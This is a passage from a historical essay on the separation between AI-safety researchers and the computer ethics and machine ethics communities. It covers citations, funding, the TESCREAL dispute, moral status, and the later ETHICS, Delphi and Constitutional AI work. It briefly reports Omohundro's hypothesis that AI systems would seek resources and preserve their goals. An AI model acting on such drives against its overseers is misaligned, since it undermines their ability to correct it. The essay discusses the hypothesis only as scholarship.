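A field's topic depends partly on which harms its researchers decide matter most, and that decision also needs explaining. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, examine the simple view that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. By that definition, a study of racial bias in a program that learns to approve loans would count as AI safety. They argue that the definition conflicts with how researchers in the field talk, partly because those researchers tend to describe their goal as preventing catastrophes from future systems.

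Academic training is a poor guide to who joined which group, because machine ethics and the superintelligence-risk community each included both philosophers and computer scientists. In a discourse analysis published in *AI and Society* in 2021, Ross Graham compared how technical and philosophical writers discussed the ethics of AGI in academic work. This method can help explain how training affects the way people discuss AGI. It cannot explain why most computer ethicists did not discuss AGI at all, because everyone in the comparison had already taken up the subject.

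### Different ideas of how to do good

These plans depended on reaching different readers. Computer ethicists mainly needed to reach students and professionals, machine ethicists needed to convince sceptics, and Yudkowsky needed programmers and donors. A textbook chapter would have been little help to Yudkowsky in 2000, and a lecturer preparing a class on privacy would have had no use for an essay on seed AI.

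SIAI paid little attention to academic publishing while it was trying to build a seed AI, and contributed more to academic conferences and books after it set out to foster a research community. This at most suggests that SIAI's plans affected its engagement with academia, because there were only a handful of events and they depended heavily on individuals such as Muehlhauser, who liked reading academic literature.

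Different timescales probably widened the gap. A curriculum committee can take years to approve a course, which is tolerable if the course will still be useful in ten years, but Yudkowsky's original target for superintelligence was 2010. Some researchers still reason from short timelines. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said that someone who expects AGI within two years might feel there is no time to stand around writing papers.

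This explanation accounts less well for the silence on the academic side. Machine ethicists, like SIAI, wanted to influence the designers of intelligent machines, so they had a reason to use SIAI's work if they thought it was relevant. A better explanation is their doubt about when such machines would arrive and whether anyone could yet say how they would work.

### Money, journals and blogs

Donors did not ask SIAI how many journal articles it had published, at least in its first decade, and LessWrong's writers could reach an audience without going through referees. In the 2011 LessWrong discussion of machine ethics, one commenter called citation "mostly a signaling issue" and asked why anyone should bother if readers would take the work seriously without it. Academics bother because a referee may reject a paper that omits the relevant literature, and because citations help readers check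 an argument.

The Future of Humanity Institute was part of Oxford, where Floridi also worked for part of this period, yet its research did not merge with computer ethics or machine ethics. Working outside a university therefore cannot explain the whole gap. Funding and publishing habits remain possible causes, because the institute's researchers had few of the obligations of ordinary academics.

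Publishing habits probably helped to keep the groups apart, but changing them was not enough to bring the groups together. Writers on superintelligence did publish through academic channels, in conference proceedings, a Springer volume and a philosophy journal, but there is little sign that machine ethicists took up their ideas.

#### A study of AI safety's culture

The most detailed social-science account is *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024) by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues. An epistemic culture is a community's shared way of producing knowledge and deciding what counts as knowledge. According to Princeton CITP, Ahmed began the work with Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang, her colleagues at a Princeton research centre.

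They analysed four ways the AI safety community forms and spreads its ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They argued that these activities reinforce one another. A student might join a reading group, find the forums, take career advice, and go to work for an AI company while still reading research on the same forums. By then the student's friends, employer and reading would all come from one community, even if nobody had forbidden outside reading.

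In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), a podcast interview, Ahmed said the group chose the subject in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency fortune was paying for a rapid expansion. Some of the money paid for computer science professors to take a term off teaching. Ahmed thought some recipients saw it as an ordinary grant and did not look into the ideas behind it. People also told Ahmed that they liked the effective altruism community but disagreed with some of the ideas of the movement, which aims to use evidence and reason to do the most good.

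This is good evidence of how a community can sustain itself, but most of it comes from long after the separation began. In 2005, SIAI had far less money and far fewer recruits. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to examine the AI ethics community in depth, so they could not show that the habits they described were unique to AI safety.

The history of their own article suggests that AI ethics has some similar habits, since critics of the AI industry also responded to unwelcoming venues by publishing together. The article appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* that Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf edited. Burrell told Hendrix that papers about power in AI were "not really finding a home" elsewhere, so the editors gathered them and had the contributors review one another's work. Metcalf recalled that earlier reviewers had discouraged authors from naming power or sounding negative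 about the computing community.

#### The debate over insularity

In 2025 the news site Transformer renewed the complaint that AI safety researchers talk mainly to one another. It praised their speed and their lively public discussion without paywalls, but objected that a few funders and social circles dominate the field, and that some newcomers to research on the inner workings of language models reinvent methods that other specialists already have. Coefficient Giving, a funder with roots in effective altruism, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to powerful AI. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

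In 2023, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual machine learning venues. They said that they already worked with the people they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write such papers, and were too busy. The first reason makes the separation self-sustaining, because researchers whose useful colleagues are all in their own community gain little from publishing elsewhere, and so meet few useful colleagues outside it.

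The habits of the 2000s do not fully explain the insularity of 2025, which also has newer causes. AI companies control the best models, experiments need expensive computers, and a three-month review feels long when models change so fast.

Peer review does not guarantee a broader discussion either. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large academic databases for work on existential risk from AI. They found 233 records and, after removing duplicates and unsuitable papers, studied 81, each read by at least two of the three researchers. They found many speculative claims and little attention to infrastructure, politics or the power of large companies. They had excluded blogs and other unreviewed writing, so these faults had passed peer review. Their judgement partly reflects their wish to move attention towards present conditions, but readers can more easily check how rarely the papers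 discuss those three subjects.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes stricter rules for the field. A claim that a method reduces the risk of catastrophe would need independent replication or testing by people who try to break the result. An early idea would mainly need a clear label as conjecture. Researchers could show dangerous material to vetted outsiders instead of publishing it. The proposal includes audits by other disciplines, but a team could meet most of its requirements by working with another machine learning laboratory, without speaking to an ethicist. Better checking would make the research more reliable but might not end the separation. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) is about the general public instead, and blames a technical community for raising the alarm before building a broad coalition.

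### A low opinion of philosophers

Some people in the risk community looked down on academic work. In the 2011 discussion of *A brief overview of machine ethics*, one commenter said that people around SIAI thought everyone else was "below their standards". Another rejected that description and said that most researchers were either working on a different problem or making no useful progress on the right one. If an essay on Friendly AI doesn't cite the Andersons, a reader cannot tell from the omission whether the author looked down on their work, thought it irrelevant, or had never heard of it.

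Muehlhauser suspected that Yudkowsky had not read the papers in question. He wanted to explain at length why the papers' proposals would fail, and complained that SIAI was speaking a different language from professional machine ethicists. His comments are valuable because he was criticising his own side, but they are still an impression of what a colleague had read. Not everyone in the community ignored academics. Bostrom was a professional philosopher, and Muehlhauser and Helm drew on published ethics, psychology and neuroscience.

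A low opinion of philosophy could explain why SIAI neglected machine ethics, but not why machine ethicists neglected SIAI. They might have taken offence at the tone of the forums, though Allen and Wallach were courteous and encouraged cooperation when they answered the community in print. SIAI's low opinion of philosophy probably widened the existing separation, especially where the subjects overlapped.

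### Doubts about AGI

AI researchers had promised too much before. The linguist Bender (2026) recounts that the US government cut back the first wave of funding after the ALPAC report of 1966, and that the Lighthill report of 1973 had a similar effect in Britain. Both reports referred to great enthusiasm and disappointing results. Researchers who remembered that history had reason to be wary of anyone who predicted a machine more intelligent than all of humanity.

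People did feel this suspicion. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded alignment researchers as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, compared the reaction to the suspicion people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion. These are two people's later recollections, but they agree with the dismissive comments that Martin Rees published in 2003.

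Cases in which such doubts kept a paper out are harder to find. The best candidate is Hibbard's rejection in 2005, but the only surviving account comes from Hibbard. Academic conferences and editors accepted papers on superintelligence between 2009 and 2013, which is evidence against gatekeeping but does not rule it out, because people who expect a rejection may never submit.

Doubts about AGI may have affected machine ethicists more than SIAI. Machine ethicists already had to defend their work against the charge that it was science fiction, and writing about superintelligence would have confirmed sceptics' suspicions. Avoiding SIAI was a sensible way to protect a small and unfamiliar field, even for someone who agreed with some of SIAI's arguments. This could have kept the two groups apart even if no papers were rejected. Michael Anderson's recollection supports this motive, but no source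 shows that a machine ethicist avoided SIAI because of it.

Some objections to AGI apply whether or not anyone can build it. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) asks researchers to set more specific goals, accept that several goals may be worthwhile, and include more disciplines and communities in choosing them. Progress in AI has made AGI much harder to dismiss as a fantasy, but it does not settle who should decide what to build. Computer ethicists have been asking that kind of question since the 1980s.

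### The TESCREAL thesis

The strongest claim about worldviews comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven connected movements or beliefs. Three of them, transhumanism, extropianism and singularitarianism, had supporters on the mailing lists from which SIAI grew. The other four are cosmism, whose modern supporters look forward to spreading intelligence through space; rationalism, here meaning the community around LessWrong; effective altruism; and longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future have great moral weight.

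In their 2024 *First Monday* article, Gebru and Torres argued that the values behind much of the drive to build AGI are "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century". According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they also argued that discriminatory attitudes from that tradition remain common in the movement to build AGI, that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, and that the people responsible use talk of safety to avoid accountability. Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle* that the argument moves from two historical waves of eugenics to the seven TESCREAL ideologies.

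Torres spent ten years in these circles and worked on AI safety. In the podcast with Hendrix, Torres argued that the profit motive is at most part of the reason for the race to build AGI. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, for instance, had been involved in this movement before they helped found DeepMind. Torres thought that without these ideologies almost nobody would now be talking about AGI.

The thesis combines several claims that need separate evidence. The overlap of people and ideas is well documented, beginning with the extropians list. Transhumanism also has a historical link to eugenics, since Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the term's modern meaning in 1957, openly supported eugenics. It is much harder to show that eugenic attitudes passed to present researchers and into their systems. That would require evidence of what those researchers believe and of decisions that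 followed from those beliefs, not just evidence of where their ideas came from. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces fears of powerful machines back to Wiener, whom Bynum also presents as the founder of computer ethics, so very different lines of thought can share an origin.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that many people in Silicon Valley share assumptions they seldom notice, such as that human minds are not unique and that the future will soon become very strange. Brennan compares these assumptions to liberal democracy, which American Republicans and Democrats share while disagreeing about nearly everything else. Yudkowsky, for example, wants an indefinite halt to AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay causes deaths. Brennan objects that Torres treats these shared assumptions as a single ideology, even though an effective altruist can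 worry about AI and reject transhumanism.

Brennan also argues that the main disagreement is about facts. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone within 30 years will worry about it more than climate change, whatever they think about distant generations. This argument is largely convincing when the risk is high and near. But Brennan goes too far in saying that the philosophy hardly matters. Two people might agree that the risk is one in ten thousand and still disagree about how much to spend on it, because one counts trillions of possible future people and the other does not.

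James Hughes and Eli Sennesh replied from the political left in "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", and returned to the subject in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025). They agreed with some of the criticisms, especially those of technology billionaires, but argued that each of these philosophies also has a progressive wing that the label hides. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* applies the critics' method to the critics themselves, tracing their talk of secular religion to twentieth-century debates in theology. That reply has the same weakness as the argument it attacks, since a claim with religious origins can still be true.

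Gebru and Torres's thesis explains the separation before 2015 poorly. Hughes's think tank, IEET, and the transhumanist Terasem Movement had both welcomed Wallach. If transhumanism had been the main obstacle, a machine ethicist should have been least welcome there. Academic critics of the time did compare belief in the Singularity to religion, so worldview mattered to some of them. But the thesis fits the hostility of the 2020s much better than it fits relations in 2009, which were distant but polite.

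### Causes that come as a package

Several of these explanations are hard to separate because one belief can produce all of them. A person who expects superintelligence within ten years will naturally study it, look for programmers instead of students, raise money from people who share the expectation, and consider a paper on reminder systems irrelevant. Nearly all evidence about that person therefore supports four of the explanations at once.

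Yudkowsky published his first essay on the Singularity in 1996, four years before he had an institute and ten years before Thiel's donation, so SIAI's funding and its treatment by academics cannot have caused his interest in superintelligence. This timing is modest evidence, but it is the main reason to rank the choice of subject above money and gatekeeping. It is weaker evidence about people who joined later, since they may have come for the community or a job and become interested in the subject afterwards.

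Unpublished records, such as referees' reports, grant applications and private letters between conference organisers, could change the ranking. Gatekeeping would rank much higher if they showed that SIAI's researchers had sent a dozen papers to *Ethics and Information Technology* and the editors had rejected them all, while the researchers' own preferences would matter more if they had never sent one. The surviving public record consists mostly of published papers and forum posts, which preserve acceptances and open contempt much better than rejections or papers that nobody thought worth submitting.

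## Which ideas crossed, and which were lost?

When the same idea appears in two literatures, it is reasonable to say that it crossed from one to the other if a citation, a shared author or a shared venue links the two uses. Otherwise, the two groups probably took the idea from a common older source or thought of it independently.

This test counts a cited idea as having crossed even if those citing it rejected it, since they must have received it first. But it misses ideas that people picked up on a forum and never credited. A shared venue is much weaker evidence than a citation, because contributors to a book often don't read one another's chapters.

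Friendly AI had crossed into machine ethics by 2012, when the machine ethicist Steve Torrance cited Yudkowsky on the idea in an article. Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University and later at the Future of Humanity Institute and OpenAI, took ideas from machine ethics. His *Limitations and risks of machine ethics* (2014) cited both the paper that introduced the moral Turing test and the Andersons' anthology.

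| Idea | Direction | Evidence before 2015 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Turing test | Machine ethics to risk research | Yampolskiy and Fox cite its inventors | Crossed; they rejected it |
| Moor's types of ethical agent | Machine ethics to risk research | Yampolskiy and Fox cite Moor | Crossed; they rejected the highest type |
| Disagreement among ethical theories | Machine ethics to risk research | Muehlhauser and Helm cite a machine ethicist | Crossed |
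| Moral psychology | Risk research to machine ethics | Two SIAI papers at a Tokyo conference | Weak crossing; both sides could read the psychologists |
| Friendly AI | Risk research to machine ethics | Torrance cites Yudkowsky | Crossed |
| Limits of machine ethics | Machine ethics to AI policy | Brundage cites machine ethicists | Crossed, and later returned |
| Moral status of machines | Both | Each side cites moral philosophers | Common source |
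| Failure of Asimov's laws | Both | The stories, and Roger Clarke's analysis of them | Common source, with one small crossing |
| Ideal preferences | Philosophy to risk research | Muehlhauser and Helm cite philosophers | Common source |
| Learning values from examples | Both | I. J. Good proposed it in 1982 | Mostly independent |
| Bias and accountability | Computer ethics to risk research | Bostrom and Yudkowsky discuss both without citing the field | Found again |
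| Value-sensitive design | Computer ethics to risk research | No known link | Lost |
| Resource-seeking and goal preservation | Risk research to machine ethics | A shared book and a shared journal issue | Arrived, but had little effect |

### Ideas that risk writers took from machine ethics

Yampolskiy and Fox rejected the moral Turing test partly because a machine that imitates people will imitate their moral mistakes. They cited the test's inventors, Allen, Varner and Zinser, who had seen this problem themselves.

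They treated Moor's typology in a similar way. They wanted machines that were "inherently stable and safe" rather than full ethical agents, which would deliberate about what is right and reach uncertain conclusions. But Moor had not asked anyone to build full ethical agents. The objection applies better to the explicit ethical agents he did recommend, such as his disaster-relief robot, which also has to weigh conflicting principles without being certain of the answer.

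Muehlhauser and Helm cited the same 2006 article by Moor with approval, quoting his advice that "More powerful machines need more powerful machine ethics." They suggested extrapolating people's wishes as a candidate for such an ethics.

Muehlhauser and Helm also quoted the machine ethicist Anthony Beavers, who had observed that philosophers still do not agree on how to tell right from wrong after more than two thousand years. They compared this with the theory of knowledge. Many philosophers defined knowledge as justified true belief until 1963, when Edmund Gettier described cases that met the definition but did not seem to be knowledge. Since then, philosophers have found counterexamples to each new definition. Moral theories face counterexamples too. Under a theory that requires people to keep their promises, for instance, somebody might have to arrive on time for lunch instead of stopping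 to save the victim of a car crash.

The Andersons had avoided moral disagreement through their choice of training cases, whereas Muehlhauser and Helm took such disagreement as a reason not to give a superintelligent machine any existing moral theory. One of the disputed theories may be true despite the disagreement, but designers who can't tell which one have the same reason for caution.

The case that ideas crossed between the fields is weaker for moral psychology. Muehlhauser and Helm took their evidence directly from psychologists. In some of the experiments they cited, people's moral judgements changed with the smell of fresh bread or whether they felt clean, and people often could not identify what had influenced them. Psychologists have since had trouble reproducing several such effects, although there is other evidence that people misjudge their own reasons. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton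 had offered machine ethicists a similar argument in Tokyo in 2009. But Allen already held a similar view of habit and principle, which he could have learned from psychology or from Aristotle.

Muehlhauser and Helm also cite one computer ethicist, Bernd Stahl, who went to Baden-Baden and later co-wrote the attack on Friendly AI. But they cite his 2002 paper for objections to a Kantian machine, so it did not introduce them to computer ethicists' usual subjects, such as liability or professional duty.

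### Torrance and Friendly AI

Torrance knew the risk literature and had at least the chance to know some of its writers, since he wrote for the Baden-Baden proceedings in 2004, a year after Bostrom's paper appeared there. In the 2012 article he suggested that writers on the singularity had perhaps done a service by showing how AI agents might become more intelligent and independent, especially as they played a growing part in designing their successors. He thought this made machine ethics more urgent, and he described its aim as ensuring that friendly AI emerged.

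Yudkowsky had treated Friendly AI as a new design problem, whereas Torrance treated it as a task for an existing field. Torrance's citation shows that he took the goal seriously, but not that he adopted any of Yudkowsky's methods, such as building an AI that wants its programmers to correct it.

Torrance also brought the idea of superintelligence into research on machine consciousness. *Super-Intelligence and (Super-)Consciousness* asks whether a superintelligent machine would be conscious too, giving researchers machine consciousness "for free". The paper takes the term "AI++", meaning superintelligence, from the philosopher David Chalmers. Philosophers could therefore come to the subject through Chalmers's 2010 article, without reading LessWrong.

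### The moral status of machines

Moral status is the clearest case of two groups working in parallel from common sources. Bostrom and Yudkowsky took their definition from the philosopher Frances Kamm: a being has moral status if it counts morally in its own right, so that some ways of treating it are wrong for its own sake. They considered two grounds for moral status, *sentience* (the capacity for experiences such as pain) and *sapience* (a group of higher abilities, including self-awareness and responding to reasons). On this view, people would need a good reason to hurt a sentient program, just as they need one to hurt a mouse, and a program with both sentience and a normal adult's sapience would have the same moral status as a human being.

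They added two principles. If two beings have the same abilities and the same conscious experience, what they are made of makes no moral difference, and neither does whether they were born or designed. Under these principles, many questions about how to treat artificial minds have familiar answers.

Suppose that a conscious copy of a human brain runs on a computer at a thousand times normal speed, so that it experiences about 17 minutes for every second on the clock. If a court sentenced it to four years in prison by the clock, it would experience about 4,000 years, but four years of experience would be over in about a day and a half. Bostrom and Yudkowsky suggested that when the length of an experience matters, it should be measured in experienced time. Such a mind might also be able to copy itself within minutes, and society could not then both let people have as many children as they like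 and promise to support every child.

Machine ethicists had discussed moral status at the 2005 AAAI symposium. In *A Robust View of Machine Ethics*, Torrance asked whether people should extend the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to humanoid robots. The "robust" answer was that artificial agents have no inherent rights unless they are organisms and genuinely sentient. This seems to contradict the principle that a being's material makes no difference to its moral status. But Bostrom and Yudkowsky allowed that material could matter by affecting whether a being is conscious, so both views can be right if only organisms can feel.

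Machine ethicists also had a dispute that Bostrom and Yudkowsky did not address. In *Artificial Consciousness and Artificial Ethics*, Torrance (2014) imagined a robot gardener that shows every sign of distress when its owner mistreats it. A *realist* thinks the robot either suffers or does not, and that a whole society could be wrong about it. A *social relationist* thinks there is no correct answer beyond the attitudes a society adopts. The philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel had defended versions of the second view.

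Torrance argued for realism because he held that whether a being can suffer is a question for science. Bostrom and Yudkowsky needed realism for their principle that the material a being is made of does not affect its moral status. The principle applies only when two beings have the same conscious experience. If society decided who counts as conscious, a society that dislikes robots could decide that none of them are, and the principle would not protect them.

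Both groups could start from existing moral philosophy without relying on each other's work. Bostrom and Yudkowsky cited Kamm and Mary Anne Warren, while Torrance discussed Peter Singer's argument for extending moral concern to animals. Bostrom and Yudkowsky used the phrase "machine ethics" several times, but the only work from that field they listed was *Moral Machines*, as further reading.

### Brundage on the limits of machine ethics

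One of Brundage's two criticisms was that machine ethics might make good behaviour more likely in some situations but could not guarantee it, because of the nature of ethics, the limits of computation and the complexity of the world. Machine ethicists had already conceded much of this.

The other criticism was that machine ethics would not be enough to secure good results for society even if researchers solved all its technical problems. If every care robot treated its patients impeccably, a health service could still use the robots as a reason to dismiss its nurses, leaving patients with hardly any human contact. Rules for how a robot should remind someone to take a pill would not prevent that. This criticism is close to the computer ethicists' concern with institutions, although Brundage approached it through machine ethics. The Hastings Center's workshop report, *Control and Responsible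 Innovation*, gives technical methods a similarly limited place, listing machine ethics and value alignment together as one part of governing AI, alongside laws, standards and insurance.

Ethicists went on to use Brundage's paper. A library record lists 37 later works that cite it, including three in *Ethics and Information Technology*, the computer ethicists' journal. One of the 37, Sparrow's *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), goes considerably further than Brundage and argues that the project of building ethics into machines rests on a mistaken idea of what ethics is. Brundage's criticisms leave engineers with useful work to do, but if Sparrow is right, better engineering will not help.

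### Ideas with a common source

Writers in both communities criticised Asimov's laws of robotics, but they had little need to borrow the criticism from each other, because most of Asimov's stories are about the laws going wrong. Yampolskiy and Fox credited the best analysis to Roger Clarke, who wrote about information technology in the early 1990s. They also warned against relying on fiction, even to criticise it, because real laws might fail in duller ways than a story needs. Muehlhauser and Helm did take one point from Wallach and Allen, that a single rule can conflict with itself, as when a machine must never harm people but every option, including doing nothing, will harm somebody.

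Ideal-preference theories, which came from moral philosophy, define what is good for people as what they would want if they were better informed and thought more clearly. Muehlhauser and Helm cited versions by Richard Brandt (1979), Peter Railton (1986) and David Lewis (1989), and placed Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition in the same family. This linked the proposal to an academic tradition eight years after Yudkowsky had published it. They also used *reflective equilibrium*, the state people reach by adjusting their principles and their particular judgements until the two fit. John Rawls had made the idea famous, and machine ethicists could draw on it just as easily.

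It is harder to say whether the idea of learning values from examples crossed between the fields. Guarini's neural network and the Andersons' programs did this on a small scale, but Muehlhauser and Helm found that Good had suggested it in 1982. Good wanted to give a machine discussions of ethics and many examples of behaviour that people called ethical, and have it work out one or more general theories. The risk community therefore had the idea from one of its own forerunners, although Muehlhauser and Helm thought it unsafe for a superintelligence.

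By 2011 some risk researchers preferred a different kind of learning, which Daniel Dewey described and Bostrom later adopted. The machine considers many possible utility functions, each of which scores outcomes according to a different view of what matters. It estimates how likely each function is to be the right one, and then chooses the action with the best average score:

value of an action = Σ P(*U*) × *U*(action)

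Here *U* is a possible utility function, and P(*U*) is the machine's estimate of the probability that *U* is right. Suppose a gardening robot assigns a 70 percent probability to its owner wanting a neat lawn and 30 percent to the owner wanting a wildflower meadow. Mowing scores 1 if the owner wants a lawn and −5 if the owner wants a meadow, and leaving the grass alone scores 0. The expected score for mowing is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−5) = −0.8, so the robot leaves the grass alone.

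MedEthEx settled on one rule and made no allowance for such doubts. The newer method is more cautious, but somebody still has to specify for the machine what counts as evidence that a utility function is right. In the gardening example, that evidence could simply be the owner's answer to a question. Nobody knew how to specify it for human values in general.

### Bias and blame, found again

Bostrom and Yudkowsky began their chapter with a problem that computer ethicists would have recognised. A bank uses machine learning to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. The program does not receive the applicants' race, yet it approves fewer and fewer black applicants. When investigators submit equally good applications from black and white applicants, it accepts only the white applicants. It may be using address data to reject people who used to live in poor districts. An auditor could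 discover this if the program were a simple decision tree, but perhaps not if it were a neural network.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky also asked who takes the blame when an AI system fails. They wrote that officials already protect themselves with procedures that spread responsibility so widely that nobody is at fault, and that the impartial verdict of a machine might protect them even better. Helen Nissenbaum had described both problems in 1996 as "many hands" and "the computer as scapegoat," two of her four barriers to accountability. Bostrom and Yudkowsky instead cited Philip Howard's *The Death of Common Sense*, a 1994 book about American law. Their references include no computer ethics, though Friedman and Nissenbaum had, like them, used software that approves loans as an example of bias.

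The older work would have helped. Someone who used Friedman and Nissenbaum's classification would have looked for the source of the bias. In the mortgage case, it comes from where people have been able to live, so hiding applicants' race from the program does not remove it. Nissenbaum had also proposed standards of care and strict liability. Bostrom and Yudkowsky listed qualities the program should have, including transparency, predictability and resistance to manipulation, but gave nobody a duty to provide them. However, they saw more clearly than most writers of the 1990s that a learning program can find a substitute for race that no designer chose.

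Bostrom and Yudkowsky concluded in "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" that current AI raised few ethical issues not already present in the design of cars or power plants, so they had little reason to look for a specialist literature on those issues. Yampolskiy and Fox mentioned computer ethics once, in a list of names for applying ethics to machines with some autonomy. The name fit poorly because most computer ethicists studied the people around the machines.

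Friedman's value-sensitive design would have been most useful for the question of whose values count. Muehlhauser and Helm asked "Whose values should be extrapolated?" but left it among a long series of open questions. They assigned the remaining work to neuroscientists, economists, philosophers, mathematicians, decision theorists and AI researchers. Someone trained in value-sensitive design would have started by identifying the people the machine would affect, then interviewed some of them. The interviews might have shown early on which disagreements an extrapolation would have to deal with, although interviews cannot reveal what Muehlhauser and Helm hoped to find out, which was what people would want if they knew much more.

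### Goals and extinction reach the ethicists

Omohundro's claims about resource-seeking and goal preservation reached machine ethicists before 2015, through *Singularity Hypotheses* and Guarini's issue of *Topoi*. Few machine ethicists seem to have built on them. A program that advises on one medical dilemma doesn't acquire resources, and its makers can change its goals whenever they like.

Computer ethics was even less suited to the risk of extinction. Accountability, liability and compensation all apply after harm has occurred. The families of the Therac-25's victims could sue, and investigators could work out what had gone wrong so that other manufacturers could avoid it. After an extinction, no one would be alive to sue or to learn from the failure. Computer ethicists could have adapted some of their tools, for example by making companies answer for risks before an accident, but there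 is little sign that they tried before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* drew wider attention to the subject in 2014.

Philosophers then began to use these ideas in arguments of their own. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, accepted much of Bostrom's reasoning but thought that a superintelligence was more likely to be ethical than Bostrom allowed. The argument runs roughly as follows:

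1. Nobody can write down a complicated goal in full. Even a machine that maximises paperclips must know whether staples count, and whether a clip too small to hold paper counts.
2. The machine must therefore learn what its final goal is.
3. Learning needs a standard of success. But if that standard is a goal, it was the machine's real final goal all along, and if there is no standard, any change of goal is arbitrary.
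4. Coherence offers a way out. A machine can revise its goals so that they fit better with one another and with its beliefs, without having coherence as a further goal.
5. A machine that reasons in this way is reasoning about what to value, which gives ethics a foothold.

Petersen borrowed an example from the philosophers Derek Parfit and Sharon Street to illustrate incoherence. Hortense does not care about pain she will feel on future Tuesdays, so she books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on the anaesthetic. But she knows that when the day comes she will care and will cancel, so she has to hire thugs to drag her future self to the hospital. Bostrom had said that intelligent agents have reason to preserve their goals, and Hortense's goals seem to change twice a week. Petersen concluded that she is irrational by Bostrom's own standard, and that intelligence therefore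 does rule out some goals.

The example is convincing about goals that conflict over time. It is a much weaker reason to expect kindness, because an agent can be consistent and still be cruel. The philosopher Allan Gibbard had illustrated this objection with a coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. Petersen acknowledged the objection, and therefore relied on both coherence and beliefs that he thought any superintelligence would have.

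In 2013 Guarini described a boundary between machine ethics and questions about superintelligence, but by the 2020s some philosophers no longer saw it. In *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem*, Arvan (2022) called keeping control of AI a famous issue within machine ethics, and cited Yampolskiy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* covers privacy, bias, machine ethics and superintelligence in a single article.

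### Moral judgement in language models

Machine ethics returned in 2020 as a way to test language models. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues published ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 examples, in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020). They cited Moor on machine ethics and advised computer scientists to learn from established ethical theories rather than "reinvent ethics from scratch". They also used Bostrom's paperclip machine in one scenario, and one of them, Andrew Critch, had worked at MIRI.

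The examples cover justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday morality. In one, somebody asks a person to walk the dog, and the model has to judge the person's excuses. It is reasonable to say that the dog had a walk half an hour ago, but not that the neighbours don't walk their dog. For well-being, the model scores each situation and succeeds if it ranks them in the same order as most people would, regardless of the size of the scores.

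The researchers knew about the problem in the story of the tanks, in which a network learned to detect sunshine. Many of their examples therefore come in pairs that differ by only a few words, which makes it harder for a model to succeed by reacting to a word such as "kill". They also threw out examples on which their workers disagreed. The Andersons had likewise limited themselves to cases on which people agreed, so neither project could show what a machine should do about a real moral controversy. Both projects also used W. D. Ross's account of duties that can conflict.

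Hendrycks and colleagues interpreted recent technical work as parts of older moral theories. They saw research on fair algorithms as dealing with one part of justice, safety constraints as resembling a system of duties, and learning people's preferences as resembling utilitarianism. This put the concerns of AI ethics and AI safety into one framework. But a model that predicts moral judgements need not act on them, a point Yampolskiy and Fox had made about the moral Turing test. Hendrycks and colleagues described ETHICS as a way to measure moral knowledge rather than instil it.

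#### Delphi and its critics

A year later Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained a model called Delphi to make such judgements, using 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations collected from ordinary people. On examples it had not seen, Delphi agreed with people 92.8 percent of the time, compared with 60.2 percent for OpenAI's GPT-3. It could also respond to small changes in wording, such as when it called killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child acceptable, and killing one to please a child wrong.

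The researchers put Delphi online, where it received more than four million queries, and the public soon found its weaknesses. On a Carnegie Council podcast, Colin Allen said that Delphi's answers opposed mashing potatoes "violently" to feed one's children but allowed genocide if it saved enough people. Allen also got the answer that it was unacceptable to put a system like Delphi on the internet.

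Allen's main complaint was that Delphi's makers had dismissed top-down rules, relied on bottom-up learning and never considered combining the two, which he and Wallach had recommended for years. Wallach had asked some of the field's better-known researchers whether anyone had consulted them, and nobody had. Allen partly blamed philosophers for hedging their advice and preferring unusual cases to practical ones.

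Judged by citations, however, machine ethics had clearly crossed. Jiang and colleagues cite Wallach and Allen as well as the Andersons, and the revised version of their paper has a philosopher, Regina Rini, as a co-author. It also presents Delphi as only the bottom-up half of a larger project. Following Rawls, the researchers say that ethics needs "work from both ends", so that principles and popular opinion can correct each other. This is close to what Allen wanted, but Delphi itself still relied only on learning, which suggests that a group can cite a field without using its most practical advice.

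#### Written constitutions

In 2022 the AI company Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles and is then trained on the results. An early version of the list drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which Torrance had considered extending to robots. By 2026 Anthropic's constitution was a long document that included reasons for most of its guidance.

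This method combines principles from above with learning from below, as Allen and Wallach had recommended. The resemblance isn't enough to show that their idea crossed. A constitution has no list of references, and engineers who were already training models with human feedback could easily have thought of writing the instructions down, so it is safer to call this a parallel. An important difference is that Allen and Wallach expected a machine to use principles to check habits it had already formed, while the developers use principles mainly to form the habits.

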